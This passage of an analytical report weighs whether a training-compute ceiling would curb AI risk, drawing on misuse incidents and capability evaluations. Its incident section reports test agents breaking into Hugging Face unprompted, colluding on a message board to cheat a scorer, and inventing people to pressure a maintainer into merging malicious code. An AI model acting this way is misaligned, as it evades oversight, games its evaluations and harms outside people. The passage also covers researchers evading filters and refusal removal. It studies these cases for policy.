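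A second estimate assumed that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive. The resulting estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate implies that a large number of AI researchers could make rapid progress with a fixed stock of chips, while the second implies that they would achieve almost nothing more than the people they replaced.

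Random error doesn't explain the disagreement, since each estimate is well away from 1 even with the larger of the error margins that Whitfill and Wu report. The data are a bigger problem, and because of them neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent more on experiments than on final training runs that year. The assumption also keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, so their second estimate can hardly show what companies do when that number changes.

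Later research has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier models grow, but it is unclear whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves open whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop them.

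TasteVal provides more direct evidence, though only at the scale of a single chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 think longer while experiments ran, it got 1.38 times as much out of its experimental compute for 53 percent more money, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. They also had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Models have closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend would close 90 percent of it by late 2030.

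### How much compute past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much computation the original experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

Many of the 36 innovations took very little computation. The experiments behind the original Transformer design of 2017 used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at full speed could do the same computation in about eleven hours. Nine of the innovations took negligible computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for training a model across many chips,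 required hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under strict limits. One limit capped each project's total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and another capped its hardware at eight H100 GPUs. Each would have allowed about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

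However, among innovations that took a meaningful amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might slow progress. MIRI's proposed limit for a single training run is also 10²⁴ FLOP, but a research project spreads its computation over many runs, so a cap on each run would interfere with much less research than a cap on a project's total.

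Barnett's method undercounts the compute that research takes. He counted the experiments in the final paper but left out the failed attempts before it, the earlier work it built on, and most of the later large-scale testing, which can take far more compute than the original research. Omitting the large-scale testing matters most for a ceiling on compute. An idea may help a large model greatly but not a small one, or the reverse, and the first paper often doesn't show which. Researchers confined to small experiments would miss some good ideas and waste effort on bad ones.

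The study covers only pretraining in open models, so it leaves out the reasoning techniques of 2024 and whatever companies have kept secret. It also counts every innovation equally. If the most valuable innovations needed the most compute, losing the half that needed the most would eliminate much more than half of the progress. On the other hand, the leading laboratories had plentiful compute throughout this research. Under a cap, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. Barnett's figures suggest that a good deal of progress would survive strict limits, but they do not establish how much.

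### What a cap, a freeze and limits on research would do

A cap on each training run would leave most of the feedback in place. Companies could keep buying chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, including their existing models. A cap might also ease the shortage of experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, that shortage arises because frontier models grow as fast as the compute available for research. A cap would stop the models from growing while the supply of chips kept increasing, so each year a company could run more experiments at the largest permitted size. Researchers could no longer test ideas that are useful only above the cap, but those ideas would not help anyone build transformative AI below it.

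Freezing the stock of chips would do more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, treats experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks. In a freeze, all three would compete with paying customers for the same chips. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so a company in its position could roughly double its research compute once by turning customers away. After that, faster progress would have to come from better thinking. If Tadepalli is right, a freeze would have prevented a large part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. But a multiplier that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year, while the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If TasteVal's trend held for large experiments, better judgment would more than make up for the missing chips. The trend probably holds less well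 for large experiments because their results take longer and cost more to check, so a freeze would most likely slow the fall in T without ending it.

Restricting research itself would address the cause. MIRI's draft would allow monitored training runs to use only approved methods, and Tadepalli's argument supports limits on R&D compute. Such limits might be enforceable for large experiments and for thousands of AIs doing research at once, because both need data centers that inspectors can find. Small experiments would be much harder to police. About half of the innovations in Barnett's list needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and MIRI's draft would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored.

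## Misuse and accidents on record

By December 2026, hackers had used AI to steal data from governments and companies, and AI agents had attacked real systems and people during safety tests. Nobody has publicly tied AI to an attack that killed large numbers of people. Incidents involve real targets, which tests can only imitate. But many incidents become public through the company that sells the model, and few reports show how much of the damage would have happened without AI.

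### Espionage and theft

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic considered it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80 to 90 percent of their work against about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that the hackers breached only a small number of their targets.

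The percentage is Claude's share of the labor. It doesn't show how many organizations the group would have breached without AI, and state hackers were breaking into such targets long before language models. Still, the campaign puts a rough upper bound on D for this kind of work. Anthropic's strongest models at the time belonged to the Claude Opus 4 generation, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

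Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking hackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole email records from at least eight organizations, proprietary software for a military drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Because its evidence matches earlier public reporting, Anthropic thinks the hackers belong to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence.

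In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that lone operators now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

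The hackers in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which it credits to their safeguards, though it may have missed some hackers. A limit on training compute that blocked only Mythos-sized models would therefore probably have prevented none of these thefts.

### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the platform's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took over a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

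Two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had shared information on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers. OpenAI says this gained them nothing because its version of the program did not make the check they were trying to get past.

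OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol". Sol itself failed every attempt on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, so on that test alone, models of this size might have seemed unable to break into a well-run company. The difference may come from the internal model's training, the target, or hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries. In any of these cases, a single model's failure on a test network is weak evidence of how much training compute a real attack needs. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

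OpenAI's safeguards for its public products were not running during the test. The company later found that ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This finding is reassuring about ChatGPT but not about open-weight models.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the break-in. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from exceptions marked in their text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit is about responsibility for the break-in, which OpenAI acknowledges its agents carried out.

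The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident of its own on August 4. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

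The exercise made this behavior more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access, asked the developers to leave their safety filters off, and in some runs mistakenly led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded from the instructions that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. AISI agrees that it never told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it cannot say when they understood that their targets were real. These objections concern the models' intentions, but for a compute ceiling it matters more that existing models can try such an attack without human direction, and that this one failed because a person was careful.

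The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic reported were publicity for powerful products. AISI sells no models, so its disclosure is harder to dismiss as publicity. Over the summer, models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that most of the models that did so got in by basic means.

### The rise in attacks since September

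In November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) detailed the rise in AI-assisted attacks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks interrupted services and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network.

The NCSC did not think AI had given attackers anything new, since the agents used tools that a typical attacker already had. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. The NCSC's assessment is compatible with Anthropic's finding that lone operators can now run large campaigns, since people who could not previously have hired a team can use the same techniques if AI does the work cheaply.

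The FBI had already warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the attack programs the NCSC named. Martin writes that this program was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. On December 5, Newsweek reported another FBI warning, that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. A month earlier, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) had predicted AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. However, a warning that attackers are targeting a sector doesn't mean they have damaged it.

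Nobody has good figures for the increase in attacks. A firm that responds to attacks sees only its own clients, and an attack by an AI agent using ordinary tools can look much like one by a fast human. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms have more attacks than they can handle and blame AI, while others have not had this problem.

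The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The difference matters for a ceiling because companies can try to cut off resellers' unauthorized access to their closed models, but nobody can cut off a model that attackers have already downloaded. If attackers relied largely on open models, then smaller training runs than those behind the leading closed models are already enough for cheap, automated attacks on poorly defended organizations. Martin's account gives no breakdown between the two sources, so this evidence is suggestive but not enough to put a figure on D.

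Some open models get part of their ability from closed ones. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu collected Claude's written reasoning through fraudulent accounts and used it to train its GLM models, some of which are open-weight. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking without Claude's safeguards, even when the copied conversations contained little about either subject.

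### Scientists whose work could support weapons

The biology section of Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of researchers whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's filters only partly stopped them, although the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) suggests otherwise.

In May 2026, the filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The researchers worked with civilian and military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the people running the service that gave the researchers access to Claude returned within days. They began using another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude later gave the project some editorial help.

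A second researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu in mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest, and Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was mainly clerical. The filters did not stop the other three projects. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The other two concerned venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons.

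Anthropic established that working scientists with access to real laboratories wanted its models badly enough to evade its controls, but it did not establish, or claim, that any of them meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because work toward a vaccine can also help someone engineer a pathogen. When Anthropic searched a month of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) also point out in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic does not consider the five cases evidence of an imminent threat.

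The cases are therefore better evidence about demand than about D. However, Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. If that is right, about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was not enough for such help with Anthropic's methods of early 2025. The claim is consistent with the precautionary safeguards on Opus 4, which mainly concerned novices and known weapons. Anthropic does not offer the same assurance about its current models.

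### Influence campaigns and false companions

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, according to The Record. The Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Their AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention.

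When these campaigns found an audience, they seem to have relied largely on older methods, such as using a credible-looking institution or an outlet that already had readers. This fits the view that reaching people is harder than persuading them. OpenAI's findings don't show that anyone changed their mind, and a denial by officials is only a sign that a claim had become visible.

In April 2026, Anthropic uncovered a fraud by a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps. About three quarters of the profiles on the apps were Claude playing a person. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. The company advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep talking. It hired real people for video calls, which the characters could not make.

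The operator's aim was money, so the case is not direct evidence about political opinion. But the users were looking for someone to talk to, which gave the operator repeated, personal contact that most persuasion experiments lack. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, even in some where users disclosed serious illness or distress. None of this required a Fable or Mythos model, so a ceiling would have to be well below the frontier to prevent it, if it could at all.

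### What companies can see

Anthropic and OpenAI can examine how people use their own models, but not how people use models running on someone else's computers. Anthropic caught one Chinese military researcher building software to target air defenses. The researcher was also running another model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude account but could not stop the other model. Victims and government agencies see the damage but often cannot identify the model that was used. The public record is therefore weakest for open-weight models, which matter most when setting a low ceiling on computing power.

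Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse, so they don't show how common misuse is. Publication also takes time. The September report includes activity from the previous December, so more incidents from autumn 2026 may still become public.

Attribution is also uncertain, because Anthropic links hackers to governments through their language, targets and methods, some of which a careful group could imitate. This uncertainty matters a great deal for sanctions or retaliation but less for D, since a model's part in a theft is the same whoever ordered it.

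### Why there has been no catastrophe

Suppose that n people or groups a year seriously try to cause a catastrophe with AI's help, and that each has a chance s of succeeding. The expected number of catastrophes a year is r = n × s, and if r stays constant, the probability of seeing none in t years is

P = e^(−rt)

About a year and a half ago, Anthropic first said it could not rule out that a model would help with weapons. Even if r had been one catastrophe a year since then, there would have been a 22 percent chance of seeing none. At the same rate, the chance would be 78 percent for the roughly three months since GPT-6 Astra's release. The absence of a catastrophe so far makes a very high rate unlikely, but it can't rule out an intolerable one.

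It also does not show why r is low. There may be few willing attackers, which would keep n small. Safeguards may be stopping attempts, or the models may not be capable enough, and either would keep s small. If the models lack the ability, D is still above today's training compute, and a ceiling could keep training compute below D. If safeguards are responsible, D is already below the ceiling, and the danger will grow as equally capable models appear without safeguards.

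The most likely explanation differs by field. There are many hackers and they already use AI, so a shortage of willing attackers can't explain why cyberattacks have remained limited in scale. Lack of ability is also a weaker explanation than it was before the summer, at least for attacks on a single company. In biology, few people want to cause mass death, filters limited at least one worrying project to weak models, and novices in the one large laboratory trial gained little from AI. All three probably contribute, but the incidents don't show how much each matters.

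The next open-weight models may help distinguish between the explanations for cyberattacks, because they should have attack skills like GPT-6 Astra's without its safeguards. If serious damage then rises sharply, safeguards were probably holding attackers back. If it doesn't, software makers may have fixed the flaws most useful to attackers in time, or attackers may be getting what they want from the cheap methods they already have.

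## Abilities found in models trained with little compute

Few published tests cover general models trained below MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. In those tests, models wrote persuasively, produced convincing fakes and showed some skill at spotting flaws in short pieces of code. Open-weight models trained with somewhat more compute, between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, answer written biology questions about as well as a leading closed model of early 2025. They also solve many hacking puzzles but have done much worse at long attacks. Models trained on DNA and proteins need far less compute, and some have already designed working viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria.

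### General models near the ceiling

Developers of open-weight models often disclose a model's size and amount of training data, so outsiders can estimate its training compute better than for closed models. Data from May 2026 lists such estimates next to each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The table includes two closed models, GPT-4 and Grok 4, for comparison.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
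|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 120 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 5.5 × 10²³ | |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 131 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
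| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |

Only the first two models are below MIRI's ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which MIRI compares with the ceiling, took four to five times as much compute as the ceiling would allow. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4, which was released six months earlier, with little more than 1 percent of Grok 4's estimated compute. The ceiling would have ruled out Kimi K2.5 too, though it used only six times the permitted compute.

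The index probably overstates the abilities of open models. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more closely to public tests. The index also measures general ability, so it can't show whether a model is dangerous in a particular field.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. It trained away the model's refusals, then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical experts and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacks the means to build such a model from scratch.

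The biology version did well on written questions and beat the human experts' score on one set of them, but it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model that spring, on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

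One of those four tests covered practical virology, the subject in which o3 had outperformed most expert virologists. So in 2025, about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP was probably enough for a model with extra training and a web browser to answer such questions at an expert level. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing. A limit on training compute affects neither, since removing refusals takes little compute and the information a browser finds is already public.

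OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. In the same month, OpenAI treated GPT-5, which took about ten times as much compute, as High in biology. If both judgments were right, D for that threshold lay between about 5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2025. Both ends of this range are uncertain, because OpenAI rated GPT-5 as a precaution, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets and better tools might have improved gpt-oss-120b's performance.

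Extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, neither model completed a single attack without hints. The gpt-oss model stopped too soon, wasted time on slow commands and misused its tools, weaknesses that would matter in any long task. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker can make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but on a live network the failures would probably reveal the attack.

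MIRI's draft limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would also restrict this kind of retraining. By MIRI's cost estimate, the attacker in OpenAI's study could afford at least ten times that much compute. But removing refusals takes much less compute than the limit allows, so the limit would mainly affect attempts to teach a model new skills.

### Short hacking tasks and long attacks

The best open-weight models of 2026 are much better at hacking than gpt-oss-120b, but the strongest evidence comes from models whose training compute is unknown. The most useful exception is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is almost ten times the compute MIRI would allow and just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

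In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI later reached a similar verdict on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, placing it about eight months behind the American frontier in overall ability.

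V4-Pro did much better on short hacking tasks than on long ones. It matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s puzzles, but completed fewer of the 32 steps in The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a weaker model than Opus. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that when an attack stalls, it is unclear whether the model lacked hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

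A simple calculation shows why good scores on short tasks can go with failure on long ones. If an attack has n steps and the model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability

P = pⁿ

By this formula, a model that completes each step 99 percent of the time would finish a 32-step attack 72 percent of the time. The figure falls to 19 percent if it completes each step 95 percent of the time, and to 3 percent if it completes each step 90 percent of the time. A difference of a few points on single steps can therefore become a large difference on the full attack. The formula exaggerates this effect for models that notice a failed step and recover by retrying it, but the retrained gpt-oss-120b often failed to do this.

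V4-Pro's main advantage is price. At advertised rates, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost $1.19, against about $85 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help a great deal if V4-Pro occasionally succeeded, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the institute's puzzles, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was still well behind the strongest closed models at hacking. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result concerns the model's safeguards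 and not its ability.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the browser test, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new and better defended networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar delay for GLM-5.3, a later model from the maker of GLM-5.2.

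These results show that long attacks no longer require a closed model, but they don't show how little training compute such attacks require. Epoch AI's May data gave no compute estimate for the GLM models released in 2026. Moonshot's models up to Kimi K2.5 took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but Kimi K3 may have taken far more. If Kimi K3 turned out to have taken only a few times 10²⁴ FLOP, the case that MIRI's ceiling is too strict would be much weaker. None of these evaluations shows a complete network attack by a model known to have been trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

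### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it presented several old flaws the model had found in widely used software. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports an attempt to reproduce some of these findings with small, cheap models. Fort works at AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, and so has a commercial interest in showing that the system matters more than the model.

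AISLE gave the models a lot of help. For a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, its staff picked out the one function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and where its input came from, and asked whether it was secure. All eight models tested found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which is below MIRI's ceiling and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results differed widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, and gpt-oss-20b missed it.

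Mythos's task was much harder because it had to search entire code bases for places worth examining. For the FreeBSD flaw, it also built a working attack by itself. None of AISLE's models found the same solution to the hardest part of that attack. Several proposed plausible-looking alternatives, which AISLE did not test. Fort says the experiments don't show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish.

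After Fort published the results, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the corrected version of the FreeBSD code. AISLE then tested several models on both versions, three times each. All of them found the flaw in the original on every run, but only gpt-oss-120b consistently recognized that the corrected code was safe. The smaller gpt-oss-20b raised a false alarm on all three runs.

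How much an alarm is worth depends on how much more often the model raises one for flawed code than for sound code:

odds of a flaw after an alarm = odds before × (alarm rate on flawed code / alarm rate on sound code)

gpt-oss-20b flagged this function every time, with or without the flaw, so its alarms carried no information. gpt-oss-120b did better, but its three correct answers are still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 63 percent. In a large program, false alarms can outnumber real flaws even when the rate is low. If 10 of 10,000 functions have flaws and a model wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound ones, it raises about 100 false alarms.

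Fort answers that other parts of a system can choose the code to examine and check each reported flaw. He argues that many cheap models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one highly capable model that searches only where flaws seem likely. AISLE's record partly supports this, because its system has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 software projects since mid-2025. But the company used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show that small models alone can do this. Building such a system also takes expertise, and an attacker who has it is already dangerous.

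Larger models also perform unevenly. On a simple exercise with code that looks unsafe but isn't, gpt-oss-20b gave the right answer, while gpt-oss-120b and many bigger, more expensive models got it wrong. The Decoder reports that in a separate attempt by the security company Vidoc using commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. A single test can rank two models in the opposite order from their general ability, so one good result from a small model is weak evidence that it could replace a large one.

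The experiment shows that in spring 2026, a model trained with 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP could recognize a fairly simple but serious flaw in code that someone had already singled out. A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not prevent new models from doing that. It might still prevent them from reliably searching a large program for flaws, which AISLE did not test.

### Fraud and disinformation on cheap hardware

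In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, looks at less spectacular harms. He first measured how quickly small models were catching up, using the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six standard tests. The model size needed to reach an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model scored only 52 percent, so the trend describes fairly modest abilities. Puri also acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

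He then estimated the computation needed to run disinformation networks, targeted email fraud, voice-cloning scams and sexual extortion with faked images. He based the size of each campaign on a real case, such as automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum, divided the campaign into pieces of text, sound and images, and measured the work on a chip. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters. A single Nvidia V100, an old data center chip, or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle most of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten V100s, available secondhand for thousands of dollars, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate for any campaign.

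Puri did not run the campaigns or show that they would succeed. He assumed that models of this size are good enough, and the evidence for that varies by task. In one experiment he cites, people recognized faked images only about 60 percent of the time, although the model that made them had fewer than a billion parameters. In another, small language models wrote persuasive political messages. Running a long fraud, in which victims reply and ask questions, is harder than producing any one message.

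His figures also concern the compute needed to run models, and a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Gemma 3 27B fits his definition of a small model, but Google trained it with more than twice the compute that MIRI's ceiling allows. The ceiling would therefore have blocked some models in this class and permitted others.

Limits on running models would not work well either. Puri found that common business and research uses, such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation systems, take more computation than any of the campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much ordinary work. Most of these harms are crimes rather than catastrophes, so their low D does not by itself refute the case for a ceiling meant to prevent catastrophe, but it does mean that governments need other defenses against fraud and propaganda, whatever ceiling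 they choose.

### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Biological-sequence models learn from DNA sequences or the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as language models learn from text. They can predict the effect of changing a sequence or propose new ones. Because they are trained on only one subject, they can reach the limits of human knowledge in it with far less compute than a general model needs.

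ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, used it to design a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known one. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, is a DNA model. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The usual formula gives

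6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Both are slightly above MIRI's ceiling, which would have permitted somewhat smaller versions.

King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) produced the result that attracted the most attention. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, they used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses don't infect people, and doctors may be able to use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics.

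Designing working viruses with so little training compute is a real achievement. Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion DNA letters, which implies 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the level at which MIRI's draft would start monitoring training runs. But the target was one of the smallest and best-understood viruses, and about 95 percent of the designs failed. Viruses that infect people have to deal with much more complicated cells and an immune system, and the experiment provides no evidence that these models could design one.

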